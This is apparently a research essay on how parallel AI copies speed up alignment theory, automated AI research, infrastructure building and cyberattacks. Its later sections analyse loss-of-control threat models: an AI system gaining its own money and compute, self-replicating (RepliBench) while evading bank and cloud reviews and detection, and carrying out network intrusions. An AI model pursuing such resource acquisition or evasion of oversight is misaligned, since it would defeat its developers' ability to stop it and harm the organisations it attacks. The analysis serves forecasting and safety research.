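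Soares used the model to criticise researchers who justify making AI more capable by the alignment work they do along the way. If AI capable enough to be catastrophic is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years for the chunks of alignment work that take 25 years and cannot be divided. In the model, alignment is then not finished in time, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of the work that can be divided.

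Soares gave the study of how an existing AI system thinks as an example of work that divides well, since many people can examine the system at once. Finding the right concepts doesn't divide, and Soares compared it with Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which seemed to require one person to think for years. Sometimes a field also has to develop a flawed set of concepts before a new generation, trained in them, can see how to replace them. Soares considered 25 years an optimistic estimate for several rounds of this process.

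Soares chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and said the real situation was more complicated. The historical examples are also selective. Some readers pointed out that Einstein and Grothendieck benefited greatly from working with other mathematicians, and one suggested testing the idea on a longer list of important discoveries.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares later added that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that making a team four times as large does not cut the time it needs to about a quarter. Talented newcomers tend to start in a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's. Soares thought that assistants and like-minded colleagues might make a leading researcher about twice as fast, but had tried several ways to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, and none had worked. If every direction took exactly 30 years to succeed, starting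 more of them would not produce a solution sooner.

The word "exactly" matters a lot here. One reader replied that if the time each direction takes is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years, the first of n independent directions succeeds after 30/n years on average. Ten researchers who work independently would then do as well as ten who cooperate perfectly.

This result depends on the possibility of very early success. Suppose instead that every direction takes at least ten years, plus an exponentially distributed wait averaging 20 years. One researcher then needs 30 years on average, ten need 12, and a thousand need just over ten. Adding researchers can remove most of the random wait, but it doesn't shorten the ten-year minimum.

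Other readers thought that most directions lead nowhere, which makes it more valuable to try many. If each has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred directions give a 63% chance that at least one works, and 300 give a 95% chance. Like the prototypes in Nelson's example, these directions are alternatives, so trying many at once does not split up the work on the one that succeeds.

AI copies would probably have the opposite problem from Soares's researchers. A copy forked from another starts with the same concepts and view of the problem, so it can join the other's project at once. One reader with academic experience guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent human researchers with similar interests fits together that well. But a thousand copies of one model may also keep choosing similar directions and so explore less than a thousand people who disagree.

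### Other ways to shorten the theory

Readers also suggested ways people could speed up the theoretical work itself. Assistants could take over a theorist's chores, and expert tutors could answer questions that would otherwise take weeks of reading. AI copies could do much of this today. These measures shorten the 25 years by helping the theorist work faster, but they don't split the theorist's work among parallel workers.

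A stronger objection is that experiments might replace much of the theory. Thousands of people made nuclear reactors mostly safe by working on them and learning from earlier reactors and their accidents. Developers discovered many faults in language models by using them, and a theorist probably could not have predicted those faults and designed the remedies in advance. If researchers can make each generation of AI safe enough to help align the next, they may never need a complete theory.

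Soares answered that there might be very little time between the first AI systems that show the dangerous problems and a catastrophe. Reactor engineers could learn from a meltdown because most of the world survived it. The experimental approach also has serial steps of its own, since each generation of AI has to be safe before researchers can rely on it to work on the next.

Defenders of Soares's view also answered the point that engineering projects can often use very large teams. They agreed that many people could help once someone had worked out what solving alignment would involve. This theoretical work is like the specification in the example software project, which has to come before the modules, except that nobody knows how long the theoretical work will take.

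### Whether 25 years of thought must take 25 years

Soares measured serial time in human years, but an AI system may do the same thinking in much less time. A person who works 2,000 hours a year takes 25 years to do 50,000 hours of work. A copy that thinks at a human pace but never stops would take 5.7 years. If it also thought 30 times as fast, as in Forethought's scenario, it would take about ten weeks.

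Speed would shorten only the part of the 25 years spent thinking. A theorist who needs an experiment on a newly trained model would still have to wait just as long for the training run. Developers might not need to wait for a new generation of researchers, because they can start a fresh copy at any time and give it only the parts of the old theory that seem worth keeping. But a fresh copy of the same model might still make the assumptions that held the old one back.

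Each copy also has to pass on what it has understood to the next. The best agents now finish checkable software tasks that take a person about a week, so 50,000 hours of work would require about 1,250 sessions of that length, each building on the one before. In software, a new copy can take over by reading the code and running the tests, but a half-formed theory has no tests, and the most useful part of a theorist's understanding may be an intuition, never successfully written down, about which ideas are promising. If each session loses some of that intuition, the 1,250 sessions will not add up to 25 years of thought. A long-horizon agent would be hardest to replace in this kind of work.

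Faster thinking would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so the 26 years in Soares's example would shrink too. Alignment theory might gain more from faster thinking because it needs few chips, while capabilities research has to wait for training runs. But developers would have to trust the AI systems doing the theory before they had solved alignment, and checking the results could again depend on people thinking at ordinary speed.

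## How growth models of automated AI research count parallel copies

Nobody can draw the dependency graph of a research field in advance, so economists who model automated AI research use a single exponent on the number of researchers to represent how well many of them can work at once. Raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.7, both values that forecasters have used, makes a million copies contribute about 60 times as much.

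Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and the rate of progress is how fast A increases. In models of AI research, A is often the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how much useful work they do with a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each one. The exponent β (beta) is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so the same number of researchers increases A by a smaller percentage each year.

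The *parallelization exponent*, λ (lambda), is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers make only as much progress as one researcher working at about 16 times normal speed.

| λ | Twice as many researchers | A thousand times as many | A million times as many |
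|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times faster | 16 | 250 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 126 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed, so a low λ makes faster copies much more valuable than extra ones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which each researcher is replaced by 30 copies that are each 30 times as fast as a person. If λ is 0.4 and nobody has to wait for experiments, the company's progress becomes 117 times as fast. Replacing each researcher with 900 copies that think at human speed would make it only 15 times as fast, although the total amount of thinking is the same.

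### Where the values of lambda come from

Historical growth rates can't settle the value of λ. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If technology and the number of researchers have both grown at steady percentage rates, the increase in L^λ must have exactly offset the decrease in A^(−β). That happens when:

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of the number of researchers

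The data therefore show only the ratio of the two exponents, not their individual values. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same point about a more detailed model. If the ratio is 1, for example, λ and β could both be 0.4 or both be 0.8. A sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 16 times as fast in the first case and 250 times as fast in the second.

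The ratio is enough to determine whether automated research would keep accelerating. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms then provide more researchers, who find still better algorithms. With fixed computing power, the rate of progress becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from historical evidence that this feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But a company's immediate gain from replacing 4,000 researchers with 200,000 copies depends on λ itself.

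The values forecasters use are mostly judgments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology across the whole economy. Tom Davidson, who has built several models of automated AI research, used 0.7 in an early one and later preferred about 0.4, while saying that there is very little evidence for any particular value.

Greenblatt found an exponent of 0.4 implausible if it applies down to a single researcher, which would mean that 1,000 average researchers and engineers at OpenAI achieve no more than one of them working 16 times as fast. Greenblatt thought 0.4 more reasonable over a narrower range, where it implies that 1,000 researchers equal 100 working 2.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's middle estimate was about 0.55 for the team sizes most likely to matter.

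Studies of software teams suggest similar values. Gote and colleagues found that open-source teams twice as large produce 40% to 56% more code, which corresponds to a λ between 0.49 and 0.64, although more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

Human teams may also be a poor guide to AI copies. Davidson has argued that λ should be higher for copies, because a growing human field has to recruit less able researchers, while copies are all equally able. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, which increases duplication and lowers λ, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

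### An exponent that falls as the team grows

Even for one kind of researcher, λ may depend on the size of the team. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay, compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. One has 800 researchers and a week to work, another has 4,000 researchers and a year, and the third is fully automated, with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people.

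To allow for heavier losses in large teams, the essay makes the first increase in staff fivefold and the second fiftyfold. This is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each increase makes progress about three times as fast. Across the whole range, 250 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, as they would with a constant λ of about 0.42. An estimate of 0.4 over a wide range could therefore hide good returns to enlarging a small team and poor returns to enlarging a big one.

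*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a reason for the decline. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later copies with tasks that are hard to divide.

The essay's best guess is that the automated company would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as the company with 4,000 people. Its researchers' 50-fold speed and the threefold benefit from having more of them would make it about 160 times as fast, even before counting their higher quality. The guess is much lower partly because the automated company has no more computing power than the other company to share among its researchers.

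### Whether lambda includes a shortage of chips

If a company hires ten times as many researchers and buys no more chips, each researcher has a tenth as much computing power for experiments. Progress then rises less than tenfold even if the researchers coordinate perfectly. Greenblatt suspected that this shortage of computing power explained part of the disagreement with Davidson. Greenblatt meant the 0.55 to cover only the losses from working in parallel, while Davidson's 0.4 perhaps also included the shortage of chips.

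Greenblatt guessed that AI researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. In a simple model where progress depends on computing power and labour, with exponents that add up to 1, this implies exponents of about 0.4 for computing power and 0.6 for labour. If λ is 0.7 for coordination alone, adding copies without adding chips has a combined exponent of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Two forecasters who agree about how well researchers work together could therefore use 0.7 and 0.4, because only the lower figure includes the limit on computing power.

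The same problem affects Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that 30 times as many AI researchers would triple the rate of progress. Their guess implies a λ of about 0.32, and their range of 1.5 to 6 times implies 0.12 to 0.53. But they assumed that computing power stayed limited, so these figures reflect that limit as well as coordination losses. A forecaster who used them in a model with a separate limit on computing power would count the limit twice.

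*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort, so historical data on human research can inform forecasts about AI research. The model then needs a separate number for how much total effort rises as AI improves, because better AI does not provide more chips for experiments.

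### A power law or a ceiling

As long as λ is above zero, extra copies always help. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, the serial share sets a ceiling. The two formulas give these speedups:

| Copies | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | Serial share 20% | Serial share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 25 | 4.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 126 | 5.0 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 16,000 | 5.0 | 100 |

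Up to about 45 copies, Amdahl's law with a 20% serial share gives a larger speedup than a power law with a λ of 0.4. With a million copies, the power law gives a speedup of 250, compared with 5 under Amdahl's law.

Results from small experiments fit either formula. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on many machines, gave one agent 16 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and had it improve a program that trains a small neural network. The agent tested 10 to 13 variations at a time and took about eight hours to reach a result that took a simulated agent, testing one at a time, about 72 hours. A ninefold speedup from 16 processors implies a λ of 0.79 or a serial share of 5%. For a thousand processors, the λ formula predicts a speedup of about 240, while the serial-share formula predicts about 19. Because the experiment used a single agent, it measured how well experiments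 run in parallel and avoided most of the coordination that a team of copies would need.

Telling the formulas apart requires results on the same problem from teams whose sizes differ by several factors of ten. With a λ of 0.4, each tenfold increase in copies makes progress 2.5 times as fast. With a serial share of 20%, progress becomes 3.6 times as fast when going from one copy to ten, 1.3 times as fast from ten to a hundred, and only 1.04 times as fast from a hundred to a thousand.

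Both formulas may be right about different things. Amdahl's describes one project of fixed size, while a research field can keep starting new projects. Copies that can't speed up one line of research may still add to progress by starting another, much as Gustafson's larger simulations kept more processors busy. The copies add less if the new projects depend on one another's results.

### Copies that cannot do some of the work

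Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the equation measures all research with one number, L. If only the total counts, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. For the same reason, enough copies of a weak model could replace a much stronger one, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a fraction α (alpha) of the tasks, unlimited copies can multiply total research effort by at most:

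(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Kwa used the same measure for coding. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. Losses from parallel work reduce the benefit further. If λ is 0.4, the rate of progress can at most double in the first case and rise elevenfold in the second. The ceiling rises only with better models that can do a larger share of the tasks.

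For progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power, AI therefore has to quickly become both able to do more of the tasks and more efficient, so that the same chips do more research. Tadepalli estimates a rate of return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for the acceleration to continue. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the data. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would probably make continued acceleration less likely.

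### How many researchers a field can absorb

The standard equation implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. With a λ of 0.4, a company would need 32 million times as many researchers to work a thousand times as fast, but the equation allows it. Trammell argues that the equation should rule out such a speedup because some research steps have to happen in order, as in the robot factory whose productivity nobody could double in ten minutes.

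Trammell proposes adding *parallelization technology* to growth models, meaning whatever lets researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is an example. The effective amount of research is then limited by the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb.

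Suppose a company replaces its 4,000 researchers with 200,000 equally capable copies. If λ is 0.4, the standard equation predicts that progress becomes 4.8 times as fast. If only 10,000 of the copies can do useful work at once, progress becomes 1.4 times as fast, and the other 190,000 add nothing until the company finds better ways to use them.

Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough for a lack of researchers to be the tighter limit. Historical data would then contain little information about the other limit, which could matter much more if the number of AI researchers grows very quickly. What happens after AI research is automated depends on how quickly that limit rises:

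| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
| Slower than research effort but faster than the technological frontier | Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

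This weakens the usual argument from the ratio of growth rates. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, automated research on fixed inputs does not explode in Trammell's model either. But if algorithms have improved faster, the ratio is no longer enough to tell whether it explodes.

Trammell argues that a company could not avoid the limit by using enough chips to run every possible experiment at once, because there are too many possible experiments. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, a structure that could store them all would be too big for light to cross in the age of the universe.

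Trammell accepts that automation could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. Each copy might become more intelligent, and AI models presumably won't leave a company to start a competitor. Developers may eventually make copies that differ in how they think more than people do.

Copies may also be far easier to coordinate than people, and Trammell expects that this could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. But if the number of copies kept growing, it could eventually reach the new limit too. Trammell doesn't estimate how fast the limit rises, so the argument adds an unknown to the forecasts but does not predict a delay.

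### Testing populations of agents on a small benchmark

To measure the limit, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. One candidate is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to get a small language model to a set level of accuracy with as little training as possible. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether that size can increase.

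The main difficulty in estimating λ is that a larger team gets further and runs into harder problems, which can slow it down even if its agents coordinate well. One solution is to compare how long different teams take to reach the same result. Suppose a hundred agents achieve in one day what takes a single agent 16 days, and every agent has the same computing power. Both had to make equally difficult improvements, so the speedup is 16-fold instead of 100-fold because the agents worked in parallel, and λ is about 0.6.

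*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper that Trammell's article summarises, also suggests studying existing improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, different agents could have found them at the same time. If some help only in combination with earlier ones, agents would probably have had to find those in sequence.

Some of the material for such a study exists. In April, METR (2026) classified the speedrun's records by how much expertise they required and where the ideas came from. Some participants imported an existing technique, such as a faster software library, while others invented a method for adjusting the model's weights. A separate agent could probably have tried an imported library at any point. But we can't tell from an idea's origin whether it worked only because of an earlier improvement.

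Existing experiments with agents don't measure the effect of adding parallel copies. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, Codex and Claude Code, that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one cut training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This shows that agents can make progress on the problem, but a comparison of two agents can't show what a thousand would add.

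In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement to NanoGPT costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and proposed comparing this with the cost of using agents. A curve of progress against cost would not be enough to estimate λ, because the same money could pay for one agent running for a long time or many running at once.

### The length of each improvement cycle

The standard equation also assumes that better algorithms speed up research immediately. In practice, an AI system has to help design its successor, and the company has to train that successor before it can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

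Including the generation time can change whether a model predicts infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose that A starts at 2 and its rate of increase is A². If the feedback is immediate, A becomes infinite after half a unit of time. If A instead increases by A² once per cycle, and each cycle takes one unit of time, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it is still finite after any number of cycles.

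Mathematicians call growth that reaches infinity by a particular date a finite-time singularity. Ord proves that when progress happens in cycles, a singularity requires both of these conditions:

- The cycles get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
- A grows without limit as the cycles continue.

Ord takes a simple example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Each doubling of computer speed makes AI researchers twice as fast, so they need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4), at which point the speed would be infinite.

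If no cycle can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years. Speed then doubles every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year. Growth is exponential from that point, and there is no singularity.

Extra copies can increase how much each cycle achieves, but no amount of progress per cycle can make up for cycles that stop getting shorter. Copies can also shorten a cycle by dividing its work, but only down to the length of its critical path. Ord considers it highly unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. An agent may be able to improve the software around it in seconds, but improving only that software would probably soon stop helping. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

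*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by adding a fixed delay to a growth model of this kind. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. If the ratio λ/β is above 1, growth is still much faster than exponential, because the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by that ratio over each delay period. With a ratio of 1.5, for example, A would grow from about 10^4 to 10^6 after one delay and to 10^9 after the next.

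The absence of a singularity therefore offers little reassurance about safety. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to actually become infinite, and treats a singularity as a sign that a model has stopped being accurate. Ord considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the cycles, settle at a fast exponential rate when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

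Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, and could also try to lengthen those times. Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new frontier models in AI research would set a minimum length for any cycle that depends on a new model, no matter how many copies work on it.

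## Acquiring money, computing power and facilities

An AI model runs on chips that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can stop it by switching them off. A system with its own money and computers would be harder to stop. It could also run more copies of itself, and money and computing power are useful for almost any other goal. Many arguments about losing control of AI therefore include a stage in which a system gains its own resources.

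How much extra copies would help with this depends on whether the resources already exist. A customer can rent chips within hours or days, but a new data centre takes years. Epoch AI estimated the lead times for AI companies that want more computing power:

| Way to get computing power | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
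| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to the wait. These estimates are for established companies, and a buyer without a credit record would probably wait longer.

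### Earning and renting with many copies

Work that earns small amounts is easy to divide among copies. Suppose a copy can earn $20 a day from online work after paying for the computing it uses. One copy would need 137 years to save $1 million, while a thousand copies would need 50 days, if there were enough customers.

But the thousand copies need computers before they can earn anything. A system that starts with one copy can't pay for a second until the first has earned enough. If its earnings let it double the number of copies every month, it takes ten months to reach about a thousand. The system can't speed this up by running more copies, because it has to earn the money for them first.

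Banks, payment companies and cloud providers also cause delays when they check customers' identities, limit credit, review accounts and hold suspicious payments. Suppose a cloud provider takes a week to approve a new business customer and accepts large orders only after the customer has paid two monthly bills. The first large order would have to wait more than two months. A thousand copies could complete the paperwork in minutes, but they couldn't speed up the provider's review or shorten the billing periods.

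Copies could deal with many institutions at once, but each new account gives someone another chance to notice a problem. Even if each account has only a 1% chance of drawing an investigation, a thousand accounts will almost certainly draw at least one, and that investigation can expose other accounts that share something with the one being investigated. Unlike a failed software test, a failed attempt to acquire resources can end the whole project.

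Many small rentals also don't add up to one large computer. They are enough to run separate copies, which need to exchange little data, but training a large model requires chips that exchange data constantly, so developers pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that spreading a training run across several sites adds points of failure. A single cloud provider will often rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months. A thousand chips for two months could support a training run about as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, but not one as large as leading developers now use.

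### RepliBench and the stages of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills a system would need to set itself up on its own computers. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover obtaining a model's weights, getting money and computing power, replicating on the new computers, and keeping access to them. The tasks include simplified versions of passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

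AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to replicate on the new computers and to keep access.

A model's average success rate across stages can be much higher than its chance of completing all of them. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but it completes all four stages only 7% of the time. If failures were independent and had no consequences, a few dozen attempts would almost certainly include a success. In the real world, as AISI points out, a system would have to complete the steps in sequence without being detected, so early failures could make later attempts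 harder.

AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. But those models date from October 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much better at long technical tasks, so they may well pass the later stages that the tested models failed. They would still have to wait for a real bank or cloud provider to review an account, and success on a simplified task does not show that they would pass that review.

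### The critical path of a large data centre

A data centre needs a site, permits, a building, electricity and chips. The developer then has to install and test the equipment. In the United States, electricity usually takes longest. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, cites an estimate by the property company JLL that the average wait for grid power is four years, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. During that time, the utility studies the new load, plans and builds lines and substations, orders equipment and gets regulatory approval. Constructing the building's shell takes 18 to 24 months.

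A simplified schedule shows how these times fit together:

| Step | Months | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 48 | The developer has a site |
| Building shell | 24 | The site and permits are ready |
| Delivery of chips | 6 | The developer orders them |
| Fitting out and installation | 5 | The shell is finished and the chips have arrived |

The five months for installation come from Epoch AI, which normally allows 150 days between the completion of a building's roof and the start of operation. If the developer already has a site and permits, the building and its equipment can be ready after 29 months, but the power arrives after 48, which leaves the building 19 months of slack. AI copies that designed the building in a day instead of several months would therefore not make it open any sooner.

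The chips have slack too, although their delivery may now take more than half a year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. In a June 2026 presentation for the agency, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf listed memory among six bottlenecks on a timeline marked from two to six years. The others were gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines and advanced chip packaging.

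New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. According to Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a typical plant completed in 2024 took 55 months to go from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation, up from 22 months in 2008. The American Public Power Association reports that the median time just to reach a connection agreement was well over three years in 2025. The wait may have begun to shorten. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at 4.8 years for plants that started operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

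A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by generating electricity on site. If that power were ready within 29 months, the example data centre could open 19 months earlier, and the building would become the critical step. Rabobank gives a lead time of 90 days for fuel cells but three to seven years for the largest gas turbines. Global orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the International Energy Agency calculates that a site relying on gas needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. The agency therefore doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster when many data centres use it.

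Some developers build much faster than the average wait for grid power would allow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned to start on electricity generated from gas on site and connect to the grid later. Developers can also start some steps early at their own risk, as vaccine makers did during the pandemic. For example, they can apply for permits before they have funding. They can also open a site in phases. Epoch AI forecast that the first part of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre would open in March 2026, 18 months before the whole site.

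### Building many sites at once

Building ten data centres at once provides ten times as much capacity as building one, but it doesn't make any of them open sooner. Each location needs its own approvals, power supply and building. Kauf counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States.

Applying for grid power in several places can shorten the wait for the first site, because some utilities are quicker than others. Suppose the wait is equally likely to be anything between three and seven years. A single site would then wait five years on average. With ten sites whose waits are independent, the shortest wait averages about 3.4 years, and adding more sites could not bring it below three.

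AI copies could easily prepare hundreds of applications for grid connections, but developers already submit duplicates to see which site gets power first. McKinsey's *Powering AI* found that US connection requests total about nine times its forecast of data-centre demand in 2030. Utilities have to sort through these requests, so duplicates that help one developer can lengthen the queue for everyone.

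### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that the AI company xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, online in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said this took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). According to Epoch AI, xAI had been told to expect two years. The company then doubled the size of the cluster in about another 92 days.

| Step | What xAI did | Effect on the chain |
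|---|---|---|
| Building | Moved into a vacant factory | Removed most of the construction |
| Installation | Got the cluster running in 19 days | Shortened the step |
| Grid connection | Used gas turbines on the site | Let the cluster start before the step was complete |
| Air permits | Ran the turbines as portable equipment | Postponed the step |

The factory had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Because the factory was already built, the 122 days do not include the time needed to build it. Only the installation was clearly the same step done faster.

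At its early start, the cluster also had less power than it needed. Tom's Hardware cites initial reports of 14 gas generators producing 2.5 megawatts each, or 35 megawatts in total. It later reported that approval for 150 megawatts of grid power would let all 100,000 chips run at the same time. This suggests that xAI could not use the whole cluster at once when the 122 days ended.

The permits took even longer. The county health department said it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, according to the encyclopedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. The county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, after what Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* calls months of wrangling with environmental groups.

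The company used the same approach for a second cluster, Colossus 2. The grid could not deliver enough power in time, so the company installed portable turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where officials had decided that such equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use, which shows that a project can lose an exemption it depends on when regulators change the rules. Scientific American reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the turbines in April.

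AI copies could help a developer find shortcuts like these. They could search records of thousands of vacant factories, compare the rules in every state and look for spare generators, all at the same time. Such a search might take years off a project by finding a plan with a shorter critical path, but it could not get the chosen building ready sooner or make the turbines and chips arrive faster.

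### Many targets or one deep intrusion

Breaking into other people's computers is another way to gain resources without building anything. It shows the difference between breadth and depth more clearly than construction does, because little of the work is physical.

An attack campaign against many organisations divides almost perfectly among AI copies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described such campaigns in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) and reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that the attackers' agents tried to exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing systems "in quick succession". Some of the attacks gave the attackers a foothold for further activity.

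Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and were cheap to run in large numbers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

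A deep intrusion into one well-defended network has to proceed step by step, because what an attacker learns at one step determines what to try next. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to work through in stages. In 2025, models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages of one range, but seldom the other two. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range that simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

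On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models named in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost:

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
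|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model completed the chain 2.8 times as fast. This gain came from a better model, and the results do not show how much more copies would have helped. Several copies could test different ideas at once, but in a real network they might also attract more attention. A thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might all have failed if the range required an insight that the model could not reach.

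The test differed from a real attack in important ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. In a real attack, defenders who respond within a few hours could interrupt a 15-hour chain, so its duration matters more than it did in the test.

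Even with these limits, the results weaken the idea that AI can't carry out deep intrusions because they require a long-horizon agent. One agent can now complete at least some of them alone, so an attacker can attempt deep intrusions against many targets by running a separate agent on each. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $168,000. Each would still take hours, but they could all run on the same day.

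### Choosing goals with shorter chains

A capable system would not have to build a data centre if existing computers were enough for its purposes. It could choose plans with short chains of dependent steps, or pay people and companies that had already completed the slow steps. If so, long lead times are weak evidence of how quickly such a system could become dangerous.

Companies with enough money can already avoid these waits by acquiring in months what took the seller years. McKinsey describes developers who try to secure grid connections and then sell the project to a richer company that will build the data centre. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft signed up for well over two gigawatts of on-site power this year by leasing complete data centres from companies such as Crusoe.

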